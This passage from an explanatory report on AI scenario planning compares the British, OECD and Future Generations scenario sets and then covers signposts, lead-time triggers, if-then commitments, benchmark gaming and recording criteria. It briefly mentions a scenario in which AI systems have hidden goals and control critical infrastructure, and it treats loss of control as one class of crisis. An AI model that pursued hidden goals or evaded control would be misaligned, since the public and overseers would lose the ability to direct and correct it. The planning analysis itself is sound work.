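The scores make it possible to measure how far apart the scenarios are. A simple measure is the sum of the differences on the six scales:

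d = |x₁ − y₁| + |x₂ − y₂| + … + |x₆ − y₆|

The largest possible distance is 24. Slow Burn and Take-Off are furthest apart, at 17, and Transformation Economy and Take-Off are closest, at 8. The average over all ten pairs is 11.6, compared with an average of 9.6 for two sets of scores drawn at random. The British scenarios are therefore somewhat more spread out than random ones would be, but less than one might expect from a set that experts chose for its diversity.

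This measure weights all six scales equally, although they are not equally important to any particular ministry. Transformation Economy and Take-Off illustrate the problem. They have different causes. In Take-Off, AI automates AI research and each improvement speeds up the next, while in Transformation Economy shortages of computing power and data produce diminishing returns. They would also look different to an observer. In Take-Off, the leading American companies end up in a public-private partnership, and notable developers stop releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In Transformation Economy, two private American companies dominate, and open-weight models follow about 18 months behind.

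For an employment ministry, though, the two scenarios are nearly the same. In both, AI replaces large numbers of office workers and only half of them find new jobs. The scenarios differ for a security ministry, because AI systems generally behave as intended in one, while in the other they have hidden goals and control critical infrastructure. The ministry would have little time to find out which future was coming, because the decisive capabilities arrive "from 2029 onwards" in both.

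The table also shows that every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of 4 or 5. None of the five scenarios describes powerful AI with low adoption, though the office acknowledges that this could happen, for instance because of legal or cultural barriers. A department about to spend heavily on AI services might want to know what happens if hardly anyone uses them, and would have to write that scenario itself.

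Take-Off is the only scenario with a capability score above 3, and it also has the lowest security score. If a policy fails in Take-Off, officials cannot tell whether rapid progress or loss of control caused the failure. A sixth scenario with equally rapid progress but secure systems would separate the two.

### The OECD set

The OECD's four scenarios of February 2026, by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, differ mainly in pace: progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The end states are easy to tell apart. Hobbs and colleagues score each one on nine abilities, from language to robotics, and estimate AI's 50% time horizon on software tasks in mid-2030. The estimates are four hours if progress stalls, two days if it slows, 24 days if it continues, and more than a month if it accelerates. (METR's measurements have already passed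 the four hours.)

The causes are much less distinct. Progress might stall because existing methods reach a technical limit, investment collapses, the public becomes wary, or government policy holds it back. The difference matters to a regulator because a government can reverse its own policy but not a technical limit. The same factors, reversed, also explain acceleration. Each scenario therefore describes a range of outcomes more than it explains how any one of them comes about.

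Early observations would not separate the four scenarios well either. Hobbs and colleagues say that the trajectories "could all occur on different timescales", and give the example of rapid progress until 2027 followed by a plateau. In that case, the evidence in early 2027 would fit the "progress continues" scenario, and an observer could not rule out that progress was about to stop.

The OECD set out to describe what AI might be able to do, as a baseline for other work, and did not claim to cover every plausible future. A government that has not yet considered human-level AI would learn something important from seeing the full range. The eight variants that accompany the main scenarios may be more useful for choosing between policies. "Digital-Only AI" matches the "progress continues" scenario at language and reasoning but is weaker at vision and physical work. "Simple Robots" belongs to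 the slower scenario but handles the physical world better. A country deciding whether to retrain office workers or warehouse workers would probably learn more from comparing these two variants than from comparing "slows" with "continues".

### The Centre for Future Generations set

The Centre for Future Generations used morphological analysis on a larger scale. It began with 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI and kept the nine that were most causally independent of each other. It dropped public backlash as too far "upstream", because a backlash would matter mainly through its effects, such as a halt to larger training runs or an international agreement, and job losses as too far "downstream", because they depend largely on how autonomous AI systems become.

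The nine remaining factors were yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can at least triple the speed of AI research, or whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the US, the EU and China, have a binding agreement that restricts the most advanced models. Together they give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The centre describes four exclusions, including an escalating US-China race without automated AI research, which it considered unrealistic. Applied strictly, they leave 210 combinations. The team then grouped what remained into about ten broad stories, so most of the reduction came from judgement rather than logic.

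The exclusions needed exact definitions. One rules out combining a clear front-runner, meaning a developer at least a year ahead of all competitors, with a "narrow" American lead over China. In its list of factors, the centre defines a narrow lead as less than a year. Under that definition an American developer cannot be the front-runner, so excluding the combination makes sense in most cases. But in explaining the exclusion, the centre describes the narrow lead as at least a year, which is compatible with a clear front-runner. This is probably a slip in the write-up, but a planner who used the wrong definition would discard a plausible future.

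The centre excluded another plausible combination, in which powerful open-weight models spread without large-scale misuse, because it was less useful. It concentrated on futures in which people misuse these models. That is a reasonable way to prepare for emergencies, but it would be a bad basis for deciding whether to restrict open-weight models, because every scenario with a powerful one would also include a disaster. The published narratives reduce this problem a little, since in one ending companies release older and smaller open models with mostly good results.

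The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents a simpler framework with two variables, whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor or several dominate. It describes five core scenarios, each with two endings. The two variables allow only four combinations, so at least two scenarios must share one, and readers have to go back to the nine factors to see how those scenarios differ.

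When futures look alike at first, it is better to give them the same beginning than to invent early differences to make them look more distinct. The "Plateau" scenario has two endings, which share the same text until a leading company bets on one enormous training run in 2027. If the run yields only modest gains, investment dries up and society adapts to useful, limited AI. If it succeeds, open-weight copies follow within months and criminals use them for a wave of cyberattacks. An observer in 2026 could not tell which ending was coming, but would know what to watch in 2027.

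The British, OECD and Centre for Future Generations sets have much in common, but some of the similarity comes from shared people and methods rather than independent agreement. Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, also contributed to the centre's scenarios and advised on or reviewed the British ones. The centre says that the British 2023 set, which appeared while its own project was under way, further validated its choice of method.

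### When scenarios overlap

The Government Office for Science says its five scenarios are not mutually exclusive. Their probabilities therefore need not add up to 100%, and the set is hard to check afterwards.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) roughly tested the overlap in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They assembled a library of AI crises in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. For each class they chose three yes-or-no dimensions in advance, such as whether someone intended the harm, and looked for a crisis to fit each of the eight combinations. They then compared 29 crises with the five British worlds. A crisis scored 1 if it could happen in that world as written, 0.5 if only a weaker version could, and 0 if the world ruled it out.

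Every crisis fitted at least two of the five worlds. Mengesha and colleagues see this as good news for preparedness, because a government would need the ability to respond to a given crisis in several of the possible futures. But it also means that one such crisis would not show which future is arriving. Slow Burn rules out most of the crises, so a serious loss-of-control incident would be evidence against it but would do less to distinguish between the other four.

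The research team did the coding as a first pass and calls it illustrative. The half marks make it easier for a crisis to fit a world, and the coding records only whether a crisis *could* happen there, not how likely it is. If two worlds both allowed a major cyberattack but one made it ten times as likely, an attack would be good evidence for that world.

Mengesha and colleagues also give an example of a set with too many similar scenarios. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency once derived a list of national capabilities from 15 planning scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism. A capability that helped against terrorists would have looked useful in almost every scenario. Many planners give all scenarios equal weight to avoid estimating probabilities, but this gives the most weight to whichever subject has the most scenarios.

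Different topic labels do little to ensure that scenarios are distinct. In the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, the number of indispensable government capabilities varied about as much within a class of threat as between classes. Two "loss of control" crises could differ more in the responses they require than a cyberattack and a biological attack do. The result is tentative because the team had rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, but it supports choosing scenarios by their underlying dimensions rather than by topic.

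### Counting distinct outcomes

Abdelwahed and colleagues have tried to define distinctness precisely enough for a computer to apply. Their program, Polyscene, starts from a situation and a list of possible events, each with conditions and effects. An analyst names the *drivers*, the factors whose final values distinguish one future from another, and sets a maximum number of events. The program then searches for sequences of events that make sense and keeps one for each combination of driver values it can reach. Two sequences that reach the same combination count as the same scenario, however different their stories. The diversity of a set is its number of distinct outcomes.

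They demonstrate this on a simplified version of Shell's 1972 exercise. The two drivers are whether the oil exporters stay united and whether the Middle East is at war, which gives four possible outcomes. The program finds two acceptable scenarios within three events. In one, war breaks out, the United States resupplies Israel and the exporters impose an embargo. In the other, the exporters split and the importing economy grows.

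In a larger case, the drivers are whether each of the 15 pairs among China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States is at war, which gives 2¹⁵ = 32,768 conceivable outcomes. Starting from the situation on 1 January 2021 and allowing five events, Polyscene found eight outcomes. Together, these included wars between five of the 15 pairs, and three of those wars had broken out by January 2026: Russia-Ukraine, Iran-Israel and Iran-United States. No other pair went to war. Five pairs picked at random would have had about a 2% chance of including all three. However, the researchers built the model after the wars had happened, and they present the comparison as an illustration, not a separate test.

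The number of outcomes depends heavily on the analyst's choices. The conflict case has five outcomes with a limit of four events and eleven with a limit of seven. Adding drivers can also increase the number. The company could turn its four paths into dozens by asking about each state separately, although a law in Ohio and the same law in Oregon would require much the same response. A count therefore shows that scenarios end differently, but not whether the differences matter.

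The program counts different routes to one outcome as the same scenario, which simplifies counting but makes the scenarios less useful for monitoring. Its story of the Russia-Ukraine war has the correct outcome, but in it Russia presses demands on Ukraine and Ukraine appeals to Iran for support. A planner watching for that appeal would have been watching for the wrong thing. The program may also return a different story for the same outcome when run with different computer settings. Anyone who wants signposts therefore needs to examine several routes to each outcome.

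Polyscene also drops any scenario that ends where the organisation already expects to be, on the grounds that a scenario should challenge its readers. This would be a mistake for the company, because managers who expect path B still need a plan for it.

### From eight combinations to four paths

The company's four paths come from three yes-or-no questions, one for each critical uncertainty. The answers can combine in eight ways. The planners check each combination against the paths in the order D, A, B, C and assign it to the first one that fits.

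| US-China agreement | Federal power to block | State law enforced | Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | D |
| Yes | Yes | No | D |
| Yes | No | Yes | D |
| Yes | No | No | D |
| No | Yes | Yes | A |
| No | Yes | No | A |
| No | No | Yes | B |
| No | No | No | C |

Every possible set of answers leads to exactly one path, so the paths neither overlap nor leave gaps. Planners also don't have to exclude combinations that seem implausible. They may doubt that an agreement with China could work without a federal law behind it, but if it happened, it would still fall under one of the paths. A path's probability doesn't depend on how many combinations it contains, so Path D could be the least likely even though it has half of them.

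The four paths pass the three tests fairly well. Path D requires two rival governments to agree on inspections, path A requires a majority in Congress and normally the president's signature, and path B can come about through state legislatures while Congress does nothing. Each development would leave public traces well before the end date, and the company would need different staff for each, as described in section 1.

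Path C is the weakest of the four because it has two different causes. State officials might not enforce their laws, or Congress might override those laws without replacing them with a federal power to block models. A company would see an override coming much earlier, from votes and committee drafts, and could expect it to last longer. The planners can keep C as one path for recording the outcome but should write two stories about how it might arise.

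In December 2026, the United States and China have no agreement limiting frontier training, and no federal law lets a regulator block a frontier model. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published that month in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three major proposals before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Any one of them would put the United States on path A if it passed in its present form and no agreement with China followed.

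The bills would place different demands on the company. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

None of the three would override stronger state laws. This exposes a flaw in the first-that-fits rule, because path A covers both a country with federal power alone and one with federal and state enforcement together. The company would need state lawyers only in the second case, which looks more likely under the present bills. The planners should therefore record the answer to the state question even on path A, where it does not affect the label.

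Mengesha and colleagues report that California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 and that New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 2027. Both laws include duties to report incidents. Whether the country is already on path B depends on what "enforces" means. If it means only that a state law binds developers, the country is on path B. If it means that a state has fined a developer or taken one to court, the country could still be on path C. Two careful people could record different paths from the same facts, so the planners have to define "enforces" before they start monitoring.

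## Signposts and triggers

The company in the worked example now has four paths and a date, but it can't wait until 31 December 2028 to find out which path the country took. It needs signposts that separate the paths earlier. In symbols, an observation S is a signpost for path A against path B if

P(S | A) > P(S | B)

where P(S | A) is the probability of observing S if the country is on path A. The release of a record-breaking AI model would make the news, but it would be a poor signpost because companies will probably release such models on all four paths.

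People often confuse signposts with several related things:

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | A cause that pushes events towards some paths | Public alarm about AI |
| Trend | A sustained movement in a measurement | The doubling of METR's time horizon |
| Weak signal | A faint early sign whose meaning is still unclear | A governor who opposed AI laws stops criticising them |
| Signpost | An observation that is more likely on some paths than on others | The Senate passes a bill that lets a regulator block models |
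| Trigger | A signpost value at which a stated action or review is due | If the Senate passes such a bill, the company starts hiring for federal approvals within 30 days |

A driver that pollsters can measure may still be a poor signpost. Public alarm could lead to a federal law, state lawsuits or an agreement with China, so a rise in alarm would count against path C but would not help planners distinguish the other three. A trend is a signpost only if it would go differently on different paths. The time horizon might grow more slowly under an agreement that limits training, but the company would hear about the agreement before it saw the slowdown. A weak signal becomes a signpost once planners can say which path makes it more likely.

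A trigger adds a decision to a signpost. The company, a competitor and a state attorney general could each attach a different action to the same Senate vote.

### Working backwards from the four paths

To find signposts, planners start from the end state of a path and ask what has to happen first. On path A, a federal law gives a regulator blocking power on the last day of 2028. Before that, the president normally has to sign the bill, both chambers of Congress have to pass the same text, a committee usually has to send it to the floor, and someone has to write it. For each step, the planners ask whether the company could observe it, whether it would leave the company time to act, and whether it would be unlikely on the other paths.

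A drafted bill is an early and easily observed signpost, but it does little to show which path is unfolding, because three proposals with blocking power already exist and most bills go no further. The president's signature would be strong evidence for path A but would leave the company little time to act. The most useful signposts are the committee vote and the first floor vote, which fall between these two stages.

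Working backwards also gives the latest date for each step. New laws often give a regulator time to set up before its powers begin. If that took 18 months, the president would have to sign the law by the end of June 2027 for path A to hold on 31 December 2028. A floor vote in 2028 would then be a sign that the regulator's powers will begin after the company's date.

Path B requires a state law in force, an attorney general with the staff to investigate a developer, and a Congress that leaves the law alone. California's law already applies, so the next signpost is an investigation. But some investigations stay confidential, and a company that is not the target may not learn of one until the attorney general sues.

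Path C is harder to detect. Congress could override state laws only through visible votes, but if the states never enforce their laws, there is no event to observe. The planners can still set a deadline, such as the end of 2027, and treat a lack of enforcement by then as evidence for Path C.

On path D, both governments must be able to check each other's compliance, so they have to discuss verification well before they sign anything. Friendly statements are weak evidence for this path. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but no limit on frontier training followed.

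The result is a short list:

| Path | Signpost | Timing | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A committee approves a bill with blocking power | Leading | Party leaders may never schedule a vote |
| A | One chamber passes such a bill | Leading | The other chamber may reject or weaken it |
| A | The bill becomes law | Announces arrival | Its powers may begin after 2028 |
| B | A state publicly investigates a developer under a frontier AI law | Leading | The case may end without a penalty |
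| B | A state sues or fines a developer | Announces arrival | Congress may still override the law |
| C | One chamber passes a clause that overrides state laws and creates no blocking power | Leading | Negotiators may drop the clause |
| C | No state has publicly opened a case by the end of 2027 | Leading | A state may act in 2028 |
| D | The US and China hold formal talks on verification | Leading | The talks may fail |
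| D | Each country lets the other's inspectors visit a data centre as a trial | Leading | The governments may not agree on a limit |
| D | The agreement enters into force | Announces arrival | Either side may withdraw before the date |

None of the leading signposts is conclusive. For example, in May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. A company that had closed its state offices after the House vote would have acted too soon.

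Whether a signpost comes early enough also depends on what the company has to do. The first state lawsuit is an obvious signpost for path B, but it comes too late for a company that needs nine months to build a team of lawyers who specialize in state law. It may be early enough for a company that only wants to check its own safety reports before the state turns to other developers.

### Signposts in defence and intelligence

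*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method that RAND developed for the US Army, whose planners were trying to look up to 30 years ahead as the Cold War ended. Planners using the method start from an existing plan instead of a scenario. They list the assumptions the plan depends on, identify those that could fail within the planning period, and choose signposts for them. They also choose *shaping actions*, which are usually meant to keep an assumption true, and *hedging actions*, which prepare for its failure.

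If the company puts all its lawyers in state capitals, it is assuming that Congress will not override state laws. The override clause in the list above is a signpost for that assumption. Lobbying against the clause would be a shaping action, while choosing lawyers who could also work in Washington would be a hedging action.

Dewar and his co-authors define a signpost as an "event or threshold that clearly indicates the changing vulnerability of an assumption". They found the "clearly" requirement difficult to meet. A signpost should be unambiguous, and it should be genuine rather than staged to deceive the observer. An Army workshop tried to write signposts for four imagined worlds, two technological and two political. In one of the technological worlds, other countries had learned to defeat American long-range weapons. The participants could watch for public demonstrations and the first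 deliveries to foreign armies, and they knew roughly how long deliveries take to follow demonstrations.

Signposts for the political worlds were harder to find. In one of these worlds, the United Nations replaced the United States as the world's policeman. Dewar and colleagues argue that even if the UN intervened in each of the next seven conflicts, the change would not be certain. Workshop participants tried hard to find a single event that would settle the matter, but failed. Dewar and colleagues recommend collecting events for and against the assumption and judging them as a whole.

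AI governance is mostly political, so its planners should expect the same trouble. They have one advantage over the Army, because a law, unlike a country's role in the world, passes through formal, public stages. This makes paths A and B easier to follow than a general shift in "attitudes to regulation".

Dewar and colleagues also retell a more successful case from Peter Schwartz, a former Shell planner. Shell was considering a several-billion-dollar platform for the Troll gas field and assumed gas prices would hold. Those prices depended partly on an informal European agreement to limit the Soviet Union to 35% of the oil and gas market. If relations improved, Europe might drop the limit, and cheap Soviet gas could push prices down.

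Shell's planners asked who could lead the political opening that would have to come first. Their list of potential leaders and economists included Mikhail Gorbachev and Abel Aganbegyan, and in 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser. The appointment was public, came years before the Soviet Union collapsed, and would have been surprising if no reform were coming. But this account was written afterwards by a former Shell planner and doesn't say how many other names were on the list. Dewar and his co-authors could only presume that Shell then acted on its plan.

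In a later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar calls the most important assumptions "load-bearing". A couple's plan to dine on a restaurant patio depends on dry weather, so a morning forecast of rain is a signpost. In the book, a signpost also means that the planner should act, for instance by moving the dinner indoors, which makes it partly a trigger. Keeping the two separate is clearer, since the couple could see the same forecast and do nothing if the patio were covered.

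Intelligence analysts use a similar technique to compare explanations of what a foreign government is doing. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* calls it "indicators or signposts of change". Analysts list the events they would expect under each hypothesis or scenario, review the lists regularly, and favour the one with the most changed indicators. But a simple count can mislead, because ten routine diplomatic meetings would outweigh one trial inspection of a data centre.

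*Indicators* (2012), a Pherson Associates presentation for analysts, sets a stricter standard. It defines an indicator as a set of observations that would be very unlikely to occur together unless the suspected development were under way. For example, the US and China might hold talks on AI on any of the four paths, and they might exchange technical experts or publish lists of their large data centres for reasons unrelated to an agreement. But if they did all three within a few months, it would be hard to explain unless they were seriously working on one.

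The technique makes an analyst's reasoning easier to inspect, but there is little evidence that it makes the conclusions more accurate. RAND researchers found that US intelligence agencies strongly encouraged structured techniques like it but had made little effort to test whether they improved analysis.

### Thresholds and lead times on the Thames

Flood planners have done more than most to connect signposts to actions. Those who use *dynamic adaptive policy pathways* assume that every flood defence will eventually become inadequate. Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel (2019), in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)*, call the conditions under which a defence no longer meets its objective an *adaptation tipping point*. Planners draw the possible sequences of defences as a metro map, with stations where they can change lines.

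To know when to change policy, planners need a trigger set well before the tipping point. Raso, Kwakkel and Timmermans describe a monitoring system in *Assessing the capacity of adaptive policy pathways to adapt on time*, in which planners track signposts such as sea level and start the next action when one reaches its trigger value. If a city's planners set the trigger too late, the city floods before its new defence is ready. Setting it too early means paying for the defence before the city needs it and losing the chance to learn more first.

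For a quantity that rises steadily, the calculation is simple:

trigger = threshold − rate × lead time

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a sea wall becomes inadequate once the sea has risen 50 cm, the sea rises 8 mm a year, and a replacement takes 30 years to plan and build. Work has to start when the sea has risen 50 − 0.8 × 30 = 26 cm. If the replacement took only 20 years, work could wait until 34 cm.

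The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, has used this approach for London since it published the Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2012. According to the agency's ten-year monitoring review, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the plan was the first British strategy for tidal flooding to make recommendations for a range of possible climates. It contains several pathways and a framework for switching between them.

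London's most important defence is the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates that closes against very high tides. The agency worries about the number of closures crossing a threshold. It explains in *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* that frequent closures would leave too little time for maintenance and make the barrier less reliable. They would also harm water quality upstream and obstruct shipping. As the sea rises, the agency will have to close the barrier more often, unless it raises the defences upstream and lets higher tides through.

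Every five years the agency reviews indicators that include the number of people and buildings near the river, wildlife habitat and the condition of the defences. It also follows sea-level projections and government policy, and it updates the whole plan every ten years (*Taking an adaptive approach*). Its first five-year review, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), notes that some indicators are there to reveal changes the plan did not anticipate. Including such indicators is a sensible precaution for any scenario team.

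The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* describes the first full revision of the plan. The agency brought forward the deadline for raising the upstream defences from 2065 to 2050, and the decision on what should replace or supplement the Thames Barrier from 2050 to 2040. The earlier decision leaves 30 years instead of 20 for approval and construction before the new system has to be working in 2070. The deadline for raising the downstream defences stayed at 2040, but the agency now allows 10 to 15 years for planning them instead of five, so planning has to begin between 2025 and 2030 rather than in 2035. Two of the main changes came from more cautious estimates of how long planning and approval take.

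After the revision, the agency kept every option for the barrier open and will reassess them by 2030. It had originally favoured two, but the options turned out to be much closer in costs and benefits than before. It also cut its estimate of the habitat that the estuary will lose by 2105 from 1,200 hectares to 598. The monitoring continues, and the agency added a summary of its 15-year review to the *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* collection in August 2026.

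AI regulators have no equivalent of a tide gauge, and no single agency is responsible for the response. The arithmetic of lead times still applies, though, and exponential growth makes it more demanding. If a quantity doubles every d months and a response takes L months, then

trigger = threshold / 2^(L/d)

Suppose a regulator needs 12 months to prepare for AI systems with a 500-hour time horizon. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the regulator has to begin at about 50 hours, while those systems still seem a long way off. If the horizon doubles every seven months, the regulator can wait until about 150 hours. A factor-of-two error in the measured horizon, which is well within the uncertainty of METR's estimates for individual models, would shift the starting date by one doubling time.

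### RAND's indicators for AI

Sarma and colleagues list five areas in which decision-makers should follow AI progress, and match each with a disagreement that the evidence could help to settle:

| What to monitor | Status in early 2026 | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of reasoning that models cannot pass by memorising | Expert level on some tests, well below it on newer ones | Can current methods produce genuine reasoning? |
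| Share of AI research and engineering that AI does | Large reported productivity gains, with humans still setting the direction | Will AI speed up its own development? |
| Productivity and depth of adoption | Gains for some workers, none visible in national statistics | How quickly will AI change the economy? |
| Cost of training runs, and what the extra money achieves | $100 million to $1 billion for a frontier run | Does more computing power still bring better AI? |
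| Performance on tasks that affect national security | Broad knowledge, but limited ability to carry out complex operations alone | When does knowledge become operational ability? |

The table's indicators stay useful longer than its middle column, which gives the current status. For reasoning, the table lists models as well below expert level on ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar abstract puzzles, but elsewhere in the same study Sarma and colleagues report a score of about 85% for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on 20 February 2026. METR's time horizon then more than doubled between February and November. Anyone using the table today can keep its questions but will need to look up the current status again.

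The share of AI research done by AI is probably the most important of the five for judging how much warning there will be. It is hard for outsiders to observe because the best data are in the companies' internal productivity measures and code records. Sarma and colleagues want the companies to track it in a standard form that they could share with others if necessary. Even then the evidence would be ambiguous, because if new ideas are becoming harder to find, companies may need more automation just to keep progress at its present speed. A monitor should therefore also check whether the research is producing results faster.

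The RAND indicators would do little to distinguish the four governance paths. Rapid automation of research might frighten Congress into passing a law, or persuade it that regulation would let China take the lead. The company therefore needs political signposts to judge who will regulate its models, as well as the RAND indicators to judge what those models will be able to do.

The same study gives useful advice on matching evidence to decisions. Security measures should respond to capabilities demonstrated before a model's release, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. Policies for workers can respond to wages and job losses. Support for research should continue whatever the indicators show. But Sarma and colleagues point out that governments need years to prepare better unemployment insurance and retraining, so they need to start building these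 systems before job losses appear, though they can delay the spending until then.

### The dispute over automatic triggers

In an *if-then commitment*, an organisation promises to take a stated action if an AI model reaches a stated capability. The main argument for such commitments is that, once a model reaches that point, people find good excuses not to act. A launch date is near, a competitor is close behind, and someone can always question a test result. People agree on a rule more readily before they know whose product it will delay, and making the rule public makes it harder to abandon quietly.

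Several leading AI companies have adopted safety frameworks based on this idea, with stricter safeguards for models that have particular dangerous capabilities. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 under its framework because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It had not established that the model had done so.

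Sarma and colleagues advise against treating their indicators as "trip wires" that trigger an automatic response. AI systems have passed professional examinations, topped benchmarks designed to last for years, and attracted consumers very quickly, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. In their view, thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their significance once AI systems reach them, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

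The milestones are weaker evidence against automatic triggers than they seem. Governments had not promised to act when a model passed a professional examination, so their inaction doesn't show that such promises fail. It may just show that a milestone is easy to ignore when nobody has decided beforehand what it means. A better objection is that thresholds are hard to specify, as in the Anthropic case, where the tests did not produce a clear yes or no. Even so, the threshold led the company to act, because the company interpreted the results cautiously.

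The same RAND study recommends "clear reassessment triggers" tied to observable indicators, such as AI systems that can complete multiweek software projects on their own or AI that substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. Either one should lead planners to revise the assumptions behind their slower scenarios. This is compatible with the warning about trip wires, because the trigger requires a review but leaves the response open. For example, the company could commit to meeting within two weeks of a Senate vote without committing to hire anyone.

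The software trigger may be close. Two working weeks are about 80 hours, and METR's latest horizon was 27 hours in November 2026. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach 80 hours in about May 2027. That would not settle whether the trigger had been met, because METR's tasks are tidier than most real projects and people could still disagree about how often a system has to succeed. The written criteria would have to resolve these questions, and planners who want to hold a review before the capability arrives have only a few months to write them.

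Managers can finish a compulsory review agreeing that the evidence is interesting and still change nothing. One remedy is to name a default action that goes ahead unless the reviewers give written reasons against it. The company can take cheap, reversible actions automatically, such as putting a Washington law firm on retainer. It should hold a review before it cancels a model, but it can automatically postpone the release until the review is over.

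The Thames plan similarly commits the Environment Agency to choosing an option by 2040 without fixing the choice now. The agency has changed that deadline once, bringing it forward by ten years in response to a scheduled review. An organisation that postpones a trigger just as it falls due should have to give much better reasons.

### Gaming and saturation

A signpost can also fail because people have an interest in what it shows. Dewar and colleagues were thinking of an enemy who sends false messages, but this can happen without deception. According to *Goodhart's law*, a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. AI developers compete on public benchmarks, so they have an incentive to raise their scores even if the underlying ability doesn't improve.

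Sarma and colleagues collect several examples of benchmark scores that may be unreliable. When researchers removed an answer option from questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, OpenAI's GPT-4 guessed the missing option 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the test during training. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered on LM Arena, a public leaderboard, was tuned for conversation and differed substantially from the version Meta released. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The contributing mathematicians learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its results. OpenAI's access makes its score less reliable as a trigger, although it does not prove misuse.

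Officials can game political signposts too. An attorney general who wants to look tough could sue a developer over a late form and settle for a token fine. The company would then record that path B had begun, although the state was hardly supervising anyone.

A measure can stay useful after it becomes a target. Moore's law began as Gordon Moore's observation about the pace of progress in computer chips, and the industry turned it into a schedule that no manufacturer wanted to fall behind. The schedule probably made progress more regular, and the measure stayed useful because a company could meet it only by making better chips. An AI developer can much more easily raise a test score without building a better model. A planner choosing between two signposts should therefore prefer the one that is harder to fake.

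Even a benchmark that nobody has gamed stops measuring progress when models score near its maximum. When MMLU appeared in 2020, GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts about 90%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and many later models clustered in the high 80s. A regulator that had planned in 2020 to act when models matched the experts would have seen the top score double in three years and then almost stop rising just below the trigger, while models continued to improve in ways the test could no longer measure. METR's original tasks had the same problem in 2026.

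Sarma and colleagues recommend private test questions, tests that change every month, and a set of measures that lose their usefulness at different rates. They also want more frequent monitoring, because an annual assessment would be too slow if AI progresses as quickly as some forecasters expect. All this costs money, and a private test requires outsiders to trust whoever runs it. A cheaper precaution is to decide in advance what happens when a measure fails. If most new models score near the maximum, the planners should hold the review that the trigger was meant to start and choose a harder test.

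## Recording criteria

Suppose the company in the worked example adds "Congress gets serious about AI" to its list of signposts. Its lobbyist thinks this has already happened because three strong proposals are before Congress, but its lawyer won't count it until the president signs a bill. Neither is wrong, because nobody wrote down what "serious" means. Recording criteria prevent most such arguments if planners write them before anyone starts looking for evidence, because afterwards people know which answer suits them.

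### A full entry for path A

The phrase could refer to hearings, a committee vote, a bill that one chamber has passed, or a law. Each would matter to the company at a different time, so each needs its own entry. The entry for the law could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Statement | On 31 December 2028, a federal law enacted after 1 December 2026 lets a federal agency block a frontier AI model. |
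| Threshold | The agency can lawfully forbid or halt a model's release on that day. Reporting duties and fines do not count. The law must cover at least one model that Anthropic, Google or OpenAI offers to customers. |
| Source | The text on Congress.gov and, for suspensions, the court's published order |
| Deadline | 11:59 p.m. in Washington on 31 December 2028; the judges answer by 15 January 2029 |
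| Judges | Two employees outside the lobbying team, working separately; an outside lawyer decides if they disagree |
| Partial and disputed cases | The answer is yes or no, with a note on anything missing. If the facts stay unclear, the judges record "unclear". If the entry itself proves faulty, they record "void". |
| If the source changes | Use the Government Publishing Office's text. If Congress moves the power to another agency, the entry continues. |
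| Paths | Yes means path A, or path D if a verified agreement with China is also in force. No rules out path A but does not separate B, C and D. |

The statement excludes older laws because a lawyer could argue that existing export-control or emergency powers already let officials stop a release. Without this exclusion, the planners might find in 2029 that they had been on path A from the start.

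The distinction between "unclear" and "void" comes from the forecasting website Metaculus, which uses the terms "ambiguous" and "annulled". An unclear answer needs more research, while a void one means the entry needs to be improved.

On forecasting platforms, too, a lot can depend on one undefined word. In 2025 traders on the betting site Polymarket bet more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. He then wore a dark jacket and matching trousers to a NATO summit, and many news outlets called the outfit a suit. The rules relied on "credible reporting" and did not define a suit. Holders of a cryptocurrency token settled the dispute by voting that the outfit was not a suit.

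### Three hard cases

Suppose the Senate passes a bill granting blocking power in November 2028 and the House never votes on it. The entry for a law would be "no" because the bill hasn't become law. A separate entry for floor votes would be "yes", with the date of the Senate vote. Giving the law entry half a point would confuse the chance of a law with its existence, and the bill would expire anyway when the Congress ended on 3 January 2029.

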